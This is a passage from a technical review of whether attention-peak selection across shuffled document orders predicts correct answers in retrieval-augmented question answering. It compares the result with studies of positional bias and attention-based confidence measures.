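A selection rule can help only on questions that the model answers correctly with the documents in some orders but not others. To build its training data, *Stable-RAG* sorts questions into those answered correctly in every order, in some orders and in none. In the invented example below, the model answers four questions, each with the documents in three different orders.

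| Question | Peaks of runs with the right answer | Peaks of runs with a wrong answer | Answer with the highest peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6, 1.7, 1.8 | none | right |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.4, 1.5 | right |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.1, 2.3 | right |
| 4 | none | 2.2, 2.4, 2.5 | wrong |

A random order gives the right answer 5 times out of 12, or 42% of the time, while choosing the order with the highest peak attention gives it on three of the four questions. The whole improvement comes from questions 2 and 3, because every order gives the right answer on question 1 and none does on question 4.

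In this example, choosing the answer with the highest peak attention for each question always selects a right answer if any run produced one. Now suppose someone has only one run per question and accepts every answer with a peak above 2.0. Of the 12 runs, 6 pass, and 5 of those are wrong. The threshold also rejects four of the five right answers. The AUROC over all the runs is 0.43, slightly worse than chance, because the peaks for questions 3 and 4 are high whatever the model answers. Selecting the highest peak first and then applying the threshold doesn't fix this, since it would still reject the right answers to questions 1 and 2 and accept the wrong answer to question 4.

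The real peaks are less misleading than those in the example, since their pooled median is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The example only shows that the accuracy-by-rank result can't establish that a threshold would work. The pooled comparison is the relevant evidence for that, but it has no AUROC.

Questions like number 4 are difficult for other signals too. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) shuffled the answer options of multiple-choice questions for Qwen3-14B. When the model gave the same wrong answer in every order, all the confidence scores compared stayed high, between 0.65 and 0.89. Those scores don't use attention, and the test shuffled answer options rather than documents. But a stable mistake could plausibly produce a stable high attention peak as well, and repeating the question in more orders wouldn't expose the mistake.

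Huang and colleagues don't report how many MuSiQue questions are like 2 and 3, but their accuracies by rank set some limits. Questions that the model gets right in every order count as right at rank 20, so they make up at most 17% or 18% of the total. Questions that it gets wrong in every order count as wrong at rank 1, so they make up at most 66%. At least 16% must have both right and wrong answers, because accuracy differs by that much between the first and last ranks.

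Within these limits, the rule could be a fairly good selector or a weak one. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the model gets 15 right in every order, 57 wrong in every order, and 28 right in half of the orders. A random order would give 29 right answers on average (15 plus half of 28), and a perfect selector would give 43. To reach 34, the rule has to choose correctly on 19 of the 28 mixed questions, or 68%, compared with 50% by chance. If there were more mixed questions, the same five-point gain would mean that the rule was choosing less well.

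*Stable-RAG* offers some evidence that document order can make many answers wrong. The researchers tested Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, fixing the gold document in one of five positions and reordering the others. At least one order led to a wrong answer for 50.8% of sampled questions when the gold document came first and for 85.5% when it came fourth. Some of those questions may have had wrong answers in every order, so the share answered correctly in some orders and incorrectly in others could be much lower.

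### Where the rule is still untested

All the reported gains come from Qwen2.5 7B answering without written reasoning. Huang and colleagues also describe where the last-hop document tends to appear in other causal models' highest-peak orders, but they give accuracy by rank only for this model. It is unknown whether the rule helps the 14B version, which gets 37.1% in the original order. A much stronger model would probably get more questions right in every order, leaving fewer for the rule to improve.

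The shuffling results omit the finetuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B, an obvious gap because Huang and colleagues had already trained them and plotted their attention. The version with the changed mask loses less accuracy than the other when the gold documents are in reverse order. Its answers may therefore change less from shuffle to shuffle, leaving fewer different answers to select from, but average accuracy is a poor guide to how many individual answers change.

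The score may not work in its present form when the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The answer tokens can then attend to that reasoning and copy the name from it. All the documents might get low scores even when the answer is right, because the model attended to them earlier, while writing the reasoning. A fair test would probably have to measure attention from the reasoning tokens as well.

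There is also no test on prompts well beyond 4,000 tokens. Huang and colleagues expect order to matter more in longer prompts, because accuracy already fell when they put only five distractors between the gold documents. If so, longer prompts would produce more mixed questions and give selection more room to improve accuracy, but each extra run would also take more compute.

The most important missing comparison is with majority voting, which takes the most frequent of the 20 answers and needs no attention weights. Keeping only the highest-scoring answer is an extreme case of the weighted voting that Taubenfeld and colleagues studied, with all the weight on one run. Without a majority vote over the same shuffles, it is unclear how much of the gain requires peak attention and how much would come from any sensible way of combining 20 runs.

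No other research group appears to have published a replication of the rule or adopted it since. The most similar method is AttnRank, from *Attention Basin* (2025), which also uses attention to choose a document order but does so before the model answers. It estimates from sample prompts how much attention a model gives to each position, then places the most relevant documents where attention is high. The attention patterns of all the models in the study settled after about 400 samples, and after that each question needs only one run instead of ten or twenty. Compared with other ordering methods in the study, AttnRank gave the documents that contained the answer the highest average attention. This supports the idea that order and attention are worth managing together, but the study doesn't test the selection rule because it doesn't compare the attention peaks of right and wrong answers.

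## Whether document position explains the result

Peak attention and accuracy could rise together because both depend on the position of the last-hop document, which contains the answer. A model might attend more to any document near the end of the prompt, and also answer better when the last-hop document is there. Shuffles that put this document near the end would then produce both higher peaks and more correct answers. In that case, peak attention would indicate a favourable document order, but not whether the model had used the evidence well in a particular run.

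Keeping the answer with the highest peak could still work in that case, since it would select favourable document orders without the user needing to know which document contains the answer. But a user with a good retriever could probably get much of the same benefit from one run by putting the most relevant document in the favourable position. Someone deciding whether to trust a single answer would learn little from its peak, because a distractor at the end of the prompt could also produce a high one.

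### Where the last-hop document stands in high-peak orders

For each question, Huang and colleagues shuffled the documents 20 times and took the order with the highest peak attention. In that order, the last-hop document was usually near the end. If position had no effect on the peak, the last-hop document would appear in each of the 20 positions about 5% of the time. They saw the same tendency in other causal models, though it was weaker in the smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B.

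A document near the end of the prompt can draw attention even if it is irrelevant. Huang and colleagues found that the distractor with the highest IC score was usually the last document.

Their evidence that accuracy also depends on position is less direct. They put the gold documents in the order of the reasoning, with the last-hop document at the end, and inserted zero to five distractors between consecutive gold documents. Without finetuning, Qwen2.5 7B was most accurate when all the gold documents were together at the end, and its accuracy generally fell as the gaps grew. The finetuned versions were less sensitive to the gaps.

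Huang and colleagues attribute this fall to the distance between gold documents, but the documents' positions change too. With five distractors in each gap, the gold documents of a four-hop question are in positions 2, 8, 14 and 20, so the earlier ones have moved far from the end. The last-hop document always comes last, so the experiment can't show what happens when it moves. The shuffles could show this, but Huang and colleagues don't report their accuracy by that document's position.

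### How much position changes accuracy

The best-known evidence that position matters comes from Liu and colleagues, who used 2,655 real Google queries. They gave each model one document with the answer and 9, 19 or 29 distractors, and varied only the position of the answer document. Accuracy was often highest when that document came first or last and lowest when it was in the middle, an effect known as "lost in the middle". GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20 points depending on the document's position. With 20 or 30 documents, its accuracy in the worst positions was below the 56.1% it scored with no documents.

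*Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* tests the effects of document position and distance separately, using two-hop MuSiQue questions with 18 documents in three blocks of six. Changing the distance between the two gold documents within a block changed accuracy by an average of 1.9 points. Moving both to a different block changed it by 8.3 points. The researchers conclude that position affects accuracy and that distance has little effect, contrary to Huang and colleagues' explanation.

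The researchers also put the two gold documents in different blocks. Ministral 8B answered 29.7% of the questions correctly with both at the beginning and 18.7% with both in the middle. With one in each block it got 21.5%, which is closer to the worse figure. They call this the weakest link effect. It doesn't fit well with a purely positional explanation of the peak attention result, because accuracy in this experiment depended mainly on the gold document in the worse position, while the peak reflects only the document that gets the most attention.

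These figures also give a rough idea of how much position could explain. In Huang and colleagues' shuffles, accuracy differed by about 16 points between the highest-peak and lowest-peak runs. For position alone to produce that gap, accuracy would have to differ by at least 16 points on average between the best and worst placements of the gold documents, and by more if peak attention tracks position imperfectly. The average difference between blocks in *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* was about half that, even though both gold documents moved together. In about 71% of random orders of 18 documents, the two gold documents fall in different blocks. When they were in different blocks, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy varied by only 2.5 points depending on which two blocks they were in.

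So position probably explains some of the 16 points but not all of them. This isn't a strict limit, because the two experiments used different prompts and Huang and colleagues' experiment included questions with more hops. Some models are also much more sensitive to position than average. For example, Ministral's accuracy fell by 14.8 points when both gold documents moved from the beginning to the end.

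### The best position differs between models

Document position can explain the result only if models both attend more to documents at the end of the prompt and answer more accurately when the gold documents are there. Not every model is more accurate in that case. In *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA*, Qwen2.5 14B answered 35.7% of questions correctly with both gold documents in the first block, 28.2% with both in the middle block and 27.6% with both in the last. Qwen2.5 7B benefited from gold documents at the end in Huang and colleagues' test, but not on a different dataset of multiple-choice questions about invented news events, with unrelated documents as distractors. There it scored 62.3% with the gold documents in the first block and 58.5% with them in the last.

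Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025), in *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, tested one answer document in every position in contexts of five and ten documents. With five documents from Natural Questions and distractors on closely related subjects, Llama 2 7B scored 12.5 points lower when the answer document was last instead of first, while Mixtral, a larger open model, scored 6.8 points higher. With randomly chosen distractors, the differences shrank to 1.2 and 2.0 points. Position mattered more when the distractors resembled the answer document, and MuSiQue's creators also chose distractors that do.

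*Lost at the End* (2026) reports an extreme case for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that also reads images. On 240 questions with ten passages each, the model scored 9.2 points higher (interval 4.2 to 14.6) when one passage containing the answer was in first place than when two such passages were in fifth and tenth place. Either of the two passages was enough to answer the question, so this wasn't a multi-hop test.

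These differences suggest testing a model that attends most to the end of its context but answers best when the gold documents are at the beginning. Qwen2.5 14B may be one. Position alone would make such a model's high peaks go with wrong answers, so if choosing the answer with the highest peak still raised its accuracy, a favourable position couldn't be the reason.

### Relevant and irrelevant documents in the same place

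*Attention Sorting Combats Recency Bias in Long Context Language Models* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2023) showed that a relevant document gets more attention than a distractor in the same position, so attention does not depend on position alone. Peysakhovich and Lerer had language models write short biographies of fictional people, so that no model could know the answers from training, and asked models questions such as where a person was born. One biography contained the answer, and the others were distractors in random order. The researchers measured the attention each biography received while the model produced the first token of its answer.

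In prompts of up to 30,000 tokens, or about 180 biographies, every model examined attended most to the end of the prompt. But at any given position, the relevant biography received much more attention on average than a distractor. This happened even in models that got most questions wrong in the longest prompts. The difference appeared mostly in the middle layers.

Attention sorting moves the documents that receive the most attention to the end of the prompt before the model answers. A relevant document near the beginning might move only part of the way to the end in one round, so the method repeats the sorting. A model trained for long-document questions gained little more after two rounds, while others kept improving up to five. With 30,000-token prompts, the method more than doubled the accuracy of the models without that training.

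Peak attention can therefore reflect relevance as well as position, but it may still predict correctness only because of position. If a model favours the relevant document even when it answers wrongly, relevance could add the same amount of attention in right and wrong runs, and any difference in peak attention would then come from position. Peysakhovich and Lerer's plots don't show whether this happens, because they compare relevant documents with distractors without separating right answers from wrong ones.

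### Subtracting the effect of position

Peysakhovich and Lerer mentioned in a footnote that one might estimate the positional part of attention and correct for it, but doubted that an estimate from one task would hold for another. The researchers behind *Found in the Middle* developed such a correction the following year. They assumed that the attention to a document $d$ in place $k$ is a sum:

$$\text{attention}(d,k)=\text{relevance}(d)+\text{bias}(k)+\text{noise}$$

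To estimate the position bias, they put a meaningless dummy document at position $k$ and measured the attention it received. Subtracting this from the attention the real document receives at the same position leaves the real document's relevance, up to a constant that is the same for every document.

They checked the assumption on 100 Natural Questions examples with 20 documents each, using Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023. If one document got more attention in place 3 than in place 8, for example, another document did too in 83% of cases. If one document got more attention than another when both were tested in the same place, it also got more when both were tested in a different place in 72% of cases. Chance would be about 50% for both results. So the sum is a reasonable approximation, but it leaves out a fair amount.

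When the answer document was in the middle of a 20-document prompt, it was among the three documents with the most raw attention only 21% of the time, compared with 15% for random guessing. The document with the most raw attention was therefore a distractor in at least 79% of those prompts. After the correction, the answer document was in the top three 68% of the time. Vicuna's attention quite often reflected which document was relevant, but the effect of position hid this in the raw scores.

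The researchers also changed the model's attention to match the corrected scores while it was answering. Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model, dataset, number of documents and position of the answer document. With the answer document in the middle, it rose by 5 to 15 points. Both losses were for Vicuna on Natural Questions with the answer document first. With 20 documents, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 66.4% because the correction removed a bias that happened to favour the right document. Measuring the bias also takes extra runs, in proportion to the number of documents.

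### How the correction could change the choice between two shuffles

One could apply the same subtraction to peak attention. Documents A (last-hop), B (the other gold document) and C (a distractor) from the earlier Namibia example can illustrate this. The scores are invented and summed over layers. All the documents and the dummy have the same length, so length does not affect the scores.

| | First place | Middle place | Last place | Peak |
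|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy document | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 | |
| Shuffle 1, raw | B: 1.0 | C: 0.4 | A: 1.9 | **1.9 (A)** |
| Shuffle 1, corrected | B: 0.2 | C: 0.1 | A: 0.5 | 0.5 (A) |
| Shuffle 2, raw | B: 1.0 | A: 1.3 | C: 1.5 | 1.5 (C) |
| Shuffle 2, corrected | B: 0.2 | A: 1.0 | C: 0.1 | **1.0 (A)** |

The raw peak is higher in shuffle 1, where most of document A's score comes from being last, but the corrected peak is higher in shuffle 2, where A gets far more attention than a dummy document in the same position would. The raw peak in shuffle 2 is the distractor's score, which is high only because of its position.

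If the model answers "Pohamba" in shuffle 2 and "Nujoma" in shuffle 1, the corrected peak selects the right answer and the raw peak selects the wrong one. But the answers could be reversed. If the model can use a document more easily when it is at the end, shuffle 1 may be the better run because of its order, and the correction would remove the information that identified it as better. So a corrected peak would be better evidence of what the model found relevant, but it could be worse for choosing between answers. *Found in the Middle* uses corrected attention to find relevant documents, but doesn't test whether a corrected peak predicts a correct answer.

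### Arranging documents to suit the model

*Attention Basin* took the opposite approach and used the bias. It found that documents at the beginning and end got more attention than those in the middle in a range of open models. When 20 documents were run together as one text, without labels, punctuation or capital letters, this pattern disappeared and attention favoured the end. A positional correction measured with one prompt format may therefore be wrong for another.

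They compared AttnRank, their method of putting the most relevant documents where attention is high, with simpler orders, using five retrieved documents per question and ten models. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Order of documents | HotpotQA, ten models | 2WikiMultihopQA, ten models | HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 7B | 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.57 | 32.75 | 52.32 | 41.22 |
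| Most relevant first | 42.63 | 32.85 | 53.31 | 41.55 |
| Most relevant last | 43.55 | 34.50 | 54.64 | 43.44 |
| Most relevant at both ends | 42.85 | 32.10 | 52.18 | 39.71 |
| AttnRank | 44.72 | 34.72 | 54.55 | 43.55 |

AttnRank scored about two points higher than a random document order on both datasets. On 2WikiMultihopQA, putting the most relevant document last achieved nearly all of that gain without measuring attention. For Qwen2.5 7B, the two methods scored practically the same on both datasets.

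The 2.3-point gain for Qwen2.5 7B on 2WikiMultihopQA is smaller than the 4.5 to 7.2 points that Huang and colleagues gained on parts of the same dataset by selecting the highest peak. This again suggests that selecting by peak attention does more than find a good position. But the comparison is loose, because Huang and colleagues supplied ten documents that always included the gold ones, while AttnRank depends on a retriever that can miss or misjudge them.

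A smaller experiment in *Attention Basin* used two gold documents and one distractor from HotpotQA in all six possible orders. Averaged over the ten models, accuracy was 3.5 points higher in orders where the gold documents received the most attention than in orders where the distractor did. For Qwen2.5 7B, the difference was only one point (61% against 60%). Attention and position changed together, so these differences can't be attributed to either one alone. With only three documents in the prompt, there was also little chance that a model would overlook one because of its position.

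They also argue that position dominates attention in the early layers and content in the later ones, and AttnRank measures a model's positional preferences in the first layer. Huang and colleagues include the early layers when they compute the peak. Leaving those layers out might make the score depend less on position, without the need for dummy documents.

### Right and wrong answers with the document in the same place

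Only Hutter and colleagues come close to directly testing whether document position explains the result. They averaged attention over all heads and answer tokens in a middle layer of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Llama 2 7B, which is nearly the IC score. They plotted which position received the most attention for each position of the answer document, with separate plots for 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers.

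When TinyLlama answered correctly, it usually gave the most attention to the answer document, but when it answered incorrectly, most attention went to the first document. This clear difference held wherever the answer document was placed, so its position can't be the whole explanation for this model. With random distractors, Llama 2's attention closely followed the answer document for both correct and incorrect answers, and Hutter and colleagues found no relation between where the model attended and whether it was right.

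The two models may differ because Llama 2 had little positional bias with random distractors, so its mistakes had other causes. If so, attention would separate right from wrong answers mainly for models and prompts where document position causes mistakes. But each group has only 50 answers spread over five or more positions, which leaves at most about ten per position. The plots also show which document got the most attention but not how high the peak was.

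### The comparison that would settle the matter

If document position explains the result, peak attention should stop distinguishing right from wrong answers once the last-hop document's position is fixed. A good test would compare runs on the same question, with the last-hop document in the same position, and check whether runs with higher peaks are still right more often.

Huang and colleagues' existing data may be enough for this comparison. Twenty shuffles of one question form 190 pairs. With 20 documents, the last-hop document is in the same place in one pair out of 20 on average, which gives 9.5 matched pairs per question, or about 23,000 over the 2,417 questions. Only matched pairs with one right and one wrong answer would count. Even if only a tenth did, about 2,300 would remain, though pairs from the same question wouldn't be independent.

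The other gold documents would still move between the two runs of a pair, and their positions can matter too. New runs could avoid this by keeping every gold document in place and shuffling only the distractors. The answers would probably still vary, since *Stable-RAG* got wrong answers to many questions by reordering the documents around a fixed gold document. If higher peaks still coincided with right answers in these runs, the position of the evidence couldn't be the cause.

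A smaller but still clear difference would mean that position explains part of the original result, and the size of the remaining difference would indicate how much. Huang and colleagues report neither comparison, and no one else appears to have published one.

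## How well other attention measures predict correct answers

Huang and colleagues report no AUROC for peak attention, the largest share of attention that one document receives. Other researchers have calculated AUROCs for different attention measures, and their results range from chance to above 0.9. These results can help show whether attention contains information about correctness and which ways of combining the attention weights preserve it.

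### Concentration over tokens and over documents

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from an idea similar to Huang and colleagues'. In *Information Flow Reveals When to Trust Language Models*, they trace how much each context token contributes to the output, layer by layer, and derive two measures. Concentration is high when the answer comes from a small set of tokens, as they expect correct answers to do. Simulatability is high when the tokens that contribute most are also the most relevant. They use both to adjust the model's confidence in its answer.

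Their method has an average AUROC of 0.70, a modest improvement on 0.65 for the next best. The 0.70 is for confidence, concentration and simulatability combined, not concentration alone. A token's contribution also differs from its attention weight. Tracing contributions through the layers should indicate where information originated better than raw attention does.

A simpler measure of concentration over tokens is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a uniform distribution, which van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, computes for every attention head. If a head can attend to $T$ tokens and gives token $j$ a weight of $w_j$, its divergence is

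$$D=\sum_{j=1}^{T}w_j\log\frac{w_j}{1/T}=\log T-H(w)$$

Here $H(w)=-\sum_j w_j\log w_j$ is the entropy of the weights, which is higher when they are spread more evenly. The divergence is 0 if all tokens get the same weight and $\log T$ if one token gets all the weight. In the softmax example from the beginning, the weights 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 have a divergence of 0.27, and the more even weights 0.42, 0.16 and 0.42 have a divergence of 0.08.

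High concentration over tokens doesn't imply a high peak for one document. Take the three documents of the Namibia example again, with 100 tokens each, and suppose for simplicity that they receive all the attention:

| Where the attention goes | Shares of A, B and C | Peak attention | Divergence over tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the tokens within each document | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
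| Only to one token in A and one in B | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 5.01 |

The bottom row is roughly what one might hope for on a two-hop question, with the model drawing on one name from each gold document. It has a much higher token concentration than the other row but a lower peak. So even if attention to a narrow set of tokens does accompany correct answers, attention dominated by a single document might not, especially when the question needs two.

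### A classifier trained on all the heads

Van Dijk averages each head's divergence over the tokens of the answer. For Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers of 32 heads, this gives 1,024 numbers per answer. A logistic regression then learns a weight for each head from answers already marked right or wrong, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. These are the resulting AUROCs:

| Dataset | Task | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
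|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions without documents | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | multi-hop questions with documents | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

Only the HotpotQA prompts contain documents, so that row is the most relevant to peak attention. For Mistral on this dataset, van Dijk lists scores of 0.70 for both semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, which sample several answers and measure how much they agree. Perplexity, which is based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens, scored 0.55. TOHA, which treats the attention weights as a graph and analyzes its structure, was the best of the other methods at 0.71.

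The comparison is not quite fair to the other methods. Van Dijk took their scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning them, and semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT and perplexity don't need answers marked right or wrong, as van Dijk's classifier does. On TriviaQA, van Dijk's classifier had no advantage over one that was also trained on marked answers. With Llama, that classifier, which used the model's internal vectors, scored 0.850 and van Dijk's scored 0.835.

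The logistic regression behind these AUROCs can give a head a positive or a negative weight, so the AUROCs don't show whether concentrated attention goes with right or wrong answers. Van Dijk found that the highest divergence values were higher in wrong answers than in right ones, most clearly at the 99th percentile of each answer's values. Van Dijk's explanation is that a model can focus strongly on misleading tokens, which is close to the opposite of what Xu and colleagues assume.

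When van Dijk replaced the average divergence with the maximum, AUROC on TriviaQA fell from 0.858 to 0.795, so the extreme values don't carry the whole signal. Van Dijk also argues that the signal is mainly in factual words, but the evidence for this is weak. Named entities made up 73% of the 1% of words with the most extreme divergence, but that group contained only about 15 words, and about two thirds of all the words in those answers were named entities.

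Divergence also depends on the length of the prompt, much as peak attention depends on the length of the documents. A head that puts all its weight on one token has a divergence of 6.2 if it can attend to 500 tokens and 7.6 if it can attend to 2,000. Van Dijk checked whether length alone could predict correctness on TriviaQA, where prompts are short. Prompt length had an AUROC of 0.44, close to chance. Answer length was a better predictor, with an AUROC of 0.64 if shorter answers get the higher score (0.36 if longer ones do). Van Dijk reports no such check for HotpotQA, where the context was cut off at 2,048 tokens. The cutoff could remove a gold document from the longest prompts, which would make wrong answers more likely for those prompts.

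One clear advantage of a trained classifier over peak attention is that it outputs a probability. Its expected calibration error was about 0.06 on TriviaQA and between 0.06 and 0.10 on HotpotQA. On TruthfulQA, with only 272 questions per sample, it was above 0.20. However, someone has to mark answers to train the classifier, and probably has to mark more for each new model and type of question. None of the heads the classifier selected was common to all four datasets, or to all three models. Van Dijk leaves training on one dataset and testing on another to future work.

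### What an average over heads loses

The IC score gives every head the same weight. Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, show how averaging heads equally can hide a difference that is clear in a single head. They looked at the attention each answer token gives to the token just before it. Asked what the king is holding in a portrait of Henry VII, Llama 3.1 8B wrongly included a falcon. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at "falcon", where its attention dropped sharply.

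The researchers then compared correct and incorrect answers to TruthfulQA questions. In the head with the highest average attention to preceding tokens, correct answers had clearly higher attention than incorrect ones. When they averaged over all the heads, the difference disappeared.

Their method, RAUQ, picks this head in each layer without using any labels. It then computes a confidence $c_i$ for each answer token from the token's probability $p_i$, its attention $a_i$ to the preceding token, and the preceding token's confidence:

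$$c_i=\alpha p_i+(1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}$$

The first token's confidence is its probability, and $\alpha$ is 0.2 for question answering. Suppose "Poh" has a probability of 0.6 and "amba" has a probability of 0.9. If the attention weight from "amba" to "Poh" is 0.5, the confidence of "amba" is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the weight drops to 0.1, the confidence drops to 0.23, although both probabilities are unchanged. RAUQ averages the negative logarithms of the token confidences over the answer and uses the highest average among the middle layers as its measure of uncertainty.

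Vazhentsev and colleagues mainly report a prediction rejection ratio instead of AUROC. It measures how much average answer quality improves as up to half of the answers are discarded, least certain first. Random discarding scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Over four models and twelve datasets, RAUQ's average score was 0.41, compared with 0.31 for the probability of the whole answer. Most of that advantage came from summarization and translation. On the seven question-answering datasets, the averages were 0.39 and 0.35.

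Attention also accounts for only part of RAUQ's performance. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, restricting an older attention measure to the answer's tokens raised its ratio from 0.05 to 0.16, and then selecting heads raised it to 0.20. The full RAUQ method, which adds token probabilities and links each token's confidence to that of the preceding token, reached 0.40. RAUQ doesn't use attention for single-token answers.

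An average over heads can still be useful. Huang and colleagues found a difference in peak attention even after averaging over every head, and van Dijk's classifier didn't depend on just a few heads. Removing the 50 heads with the largest weights from its input raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.858 to 0.872. It may be that many heads attend to relevant text and only a few to the preceding token.

Attention entropy, averaged equally over the heads of a layer, distinguished wrong answers from correct ones very well in one test. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) measured the entropy of each head's attention weights at the last token of an answer. On HaluEval-QA, where each question comes with a supporting passage, average entropy in the first layer was higher for wrong answers. Without any training, this measure had an AUROC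 of 0.941 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.902 for Mistral 7B and 0.866 for Qwen2.5 7B. Classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors scored at least 0.997.

The measure did much worse on datasets without a supporting passage, even though Aiersilan used whichever of three layers gave the best score. AUROC was 0.49 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, 0.58 to 0.69 on FEVER, a set of claims to verify, and 0.64 to 0.77 on a set of simple synthetic facts. Van Dijk's classifier reached about 0.9 on TruthfulQA, which fits the idea that learned weights recover information that an equal average loses. But the tests also differed in that Van Dijk's models chose their own answers, while Aiersilan gave the models finished answers to read.

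That design also makes the HaluEval result hard to interpret. Before the first attention step, a token's vector contains information about that token alone, so first-layer attention from the last token of an answer depends only on which token it is and which tokens come before it. Aiersilan suggests that attention focuses on the relevant tokens when the passage supports the answer. In the first layer, this probably means matching words, and a wrong name that the model had copied from the passage would match too. HaluEval's wrong answers come from GPT-style models, so they may also differ from the right ones in length or in how they end. A difference in endings, such as a full stop after only one kind of answer, could produce a high AUROC regardless of what the passage says.

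### Attention to the documents themselves

Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Heads*, compared attention to whole documents between right and wrong answers. They took 5,000 HotpotQA questions, each with two gold documents and eight distractors, and moved the gold documents through nine positions. They ran the resulting 45,000 prompts on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, which Huang and colleagues also analyzed. For each head, they averaged the attention weights from the answer's tokens to the document's tokens, so a document doesn't score higher just for being long. They calculated attention from the question's tokens separately.

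A head counts as activated in a run if it gives each gold document more attention than any distractor. An expert head must be activated in more than 60% of the runs and be among the top 10% of activated heads by attention to the gold documents. Very few heads meet both conditions in all nine positions, as the definition requires.

Wu, Qu and colleagues found that when the models answered correctly, the expert heads were activated more often and gave the gold documents more attention. When the models answered incorrectly, their attention was weaker or more dispersed. The results are plotted separately for each position of the gold documents, so position can't explain the difference. They support Hutter and colleagues' finding for TinyLlama and come from a much larger set of questions. However, Wu, Qu and colleagues measured attention to the gold documents, not the highest attention to any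 document, which could be a distractor.

Stronger attention went with right answers when the position of the gold documents was the same, but across the nine positions, those with the strongest attention had the lowest accuracy. More heads were activated when the gold documents were at the beginning or end than in the middle, but their attention was weaker. Accuracy was highest at the beginning and end. Part of this pattern may come from how activated heads are defined, if only the most sharply focused heads still pass the test when the gold documents are in the middle. Even so, a score based on the strength of attention could rank document orders the wrong way round.

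The study gives no AUROC for correctness, and a user couldn't compute activation for a new question, because it requires knowing which documents are gold. But a user could choose heads on labelled questions and apply them to new ones. The researchers chose five heads of Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA and used them to rank ten documents for each of 2,486 MuSiQue questions. Of the top two documents for each question, 82.7% were gold, compared with 70.3% for BGE, the best retrieval model they tested. A natural next step would be to compute the peak from these five heads and check it against correctness. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers also ranked documents with all the heads of one layer at a time. The middle layers did best and the last layer did much worse, which is another reason to doubt that peak attention should include every layer equally.

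*Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella et al., 2026) comes closest to using attention to individual documents as a predictor. Its system retrieves up to ten chunks of text per question and measures the relative attention to each chunk in every head of Llama 3 8B. A logistic regression uses the resulting 10,240 numbers per answer to predict whether the answer is consistent, as judged by GPT-3.5. In tests on Natural Questions and a collection of twelve other datasets, the method could detect inconsistent answers with a chance of up to 77%.

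This classifier has much more information than peak attention. It receives the chunks in order of retrieval score, so it can learn, for example, that attention to the top result in a certain head is a good sign. Peak attention discards both the head and the identity of the document. Geissler and colleagues also use the classifier to judge whether an answer agrees with the retrieved context rather than whether it is correct, so an answer that repeats an error in a document could pass.

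In *Attention Weights as an Indicator*, Jin, Song and colleagues (2026) use attention to improve answers rather than to judge them. They study how document quality, document position, token type and aggregation method affect attention weights, then use the weights to rank, place and filter documents. Their training-free method outperformed the baselines they compared it with. This is good evidence that attention can indicate which documents are useful, but a model can still answer incorrectly when given a useful document.

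The documents' total share of attention can also serve as a confidence score. *AttnComp* (Luo, Cao and Luo, 2025) adds one attention layer on top of the first 13 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. In this layer, the question's tokens divide their attention between an instruction and up to 100 retrieved documents. The researchers trained the layer on 8,000 HotpotQA examples to attend to relevant documents, or to the instruction if none were relevant. Their confidence score is the documents' combined share, calculated as 1 minus the instruction's share.

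On HotpotQA, answers with a confidence score below 0.1 had an average F1 of 0.13, while those with a score above 0.9 averaged 0.91. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. The correlation between confidence and F1 was only 0.35, so confidence accounts for about 12% of the variation in F1. The correlation can be this low despite the large difference in averages if most questions fall between the two extremes. The test used the same dataset as the training.

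The documents' total share of attention also affects peak attention, but the AttnComp score depends on AttnComp's training. Luo and colleagues found that without this training, some documents still received a lot of attention when none were relevant. Peak attention uses the model's attention weights without this training, so it may be high even when the retriever found nothing relevant.

Luo and colleagues also found that attention was more spread out when a question required several pieces of text than when it depended on a single sentence or paragraph. They measured attention over sentences in a dataset of long documents. If the same holds for whole documents, a four-hop question would tend to have a lower peak than a two-hop question, even when the model answers both correctly.

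### Hard questions and wrong answers

In most of these studies, a model answers each question once, so a measure can do well just by tracking how hard the questions are. In one test on TriviaQA, van Dijk computed divergence over the prompt alone and got an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.87 for the answer's tokens. The prompt's score is the same whatever the model answers, so much of what the classifier learns may be about the question.

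The AttnComp score has the same limitation by design, since it measures the quality of the retrieved documents, which shuffling doesn't change. A perfect version would be equal for all 20 shuffles of a MuSiQue question and so couldn't help choose between them. Wu, Qu and colleagues ran each question with the gold documents in nine positions, so they could have compared right and wrong answers to the same question, but their plots pool the questions at each position.

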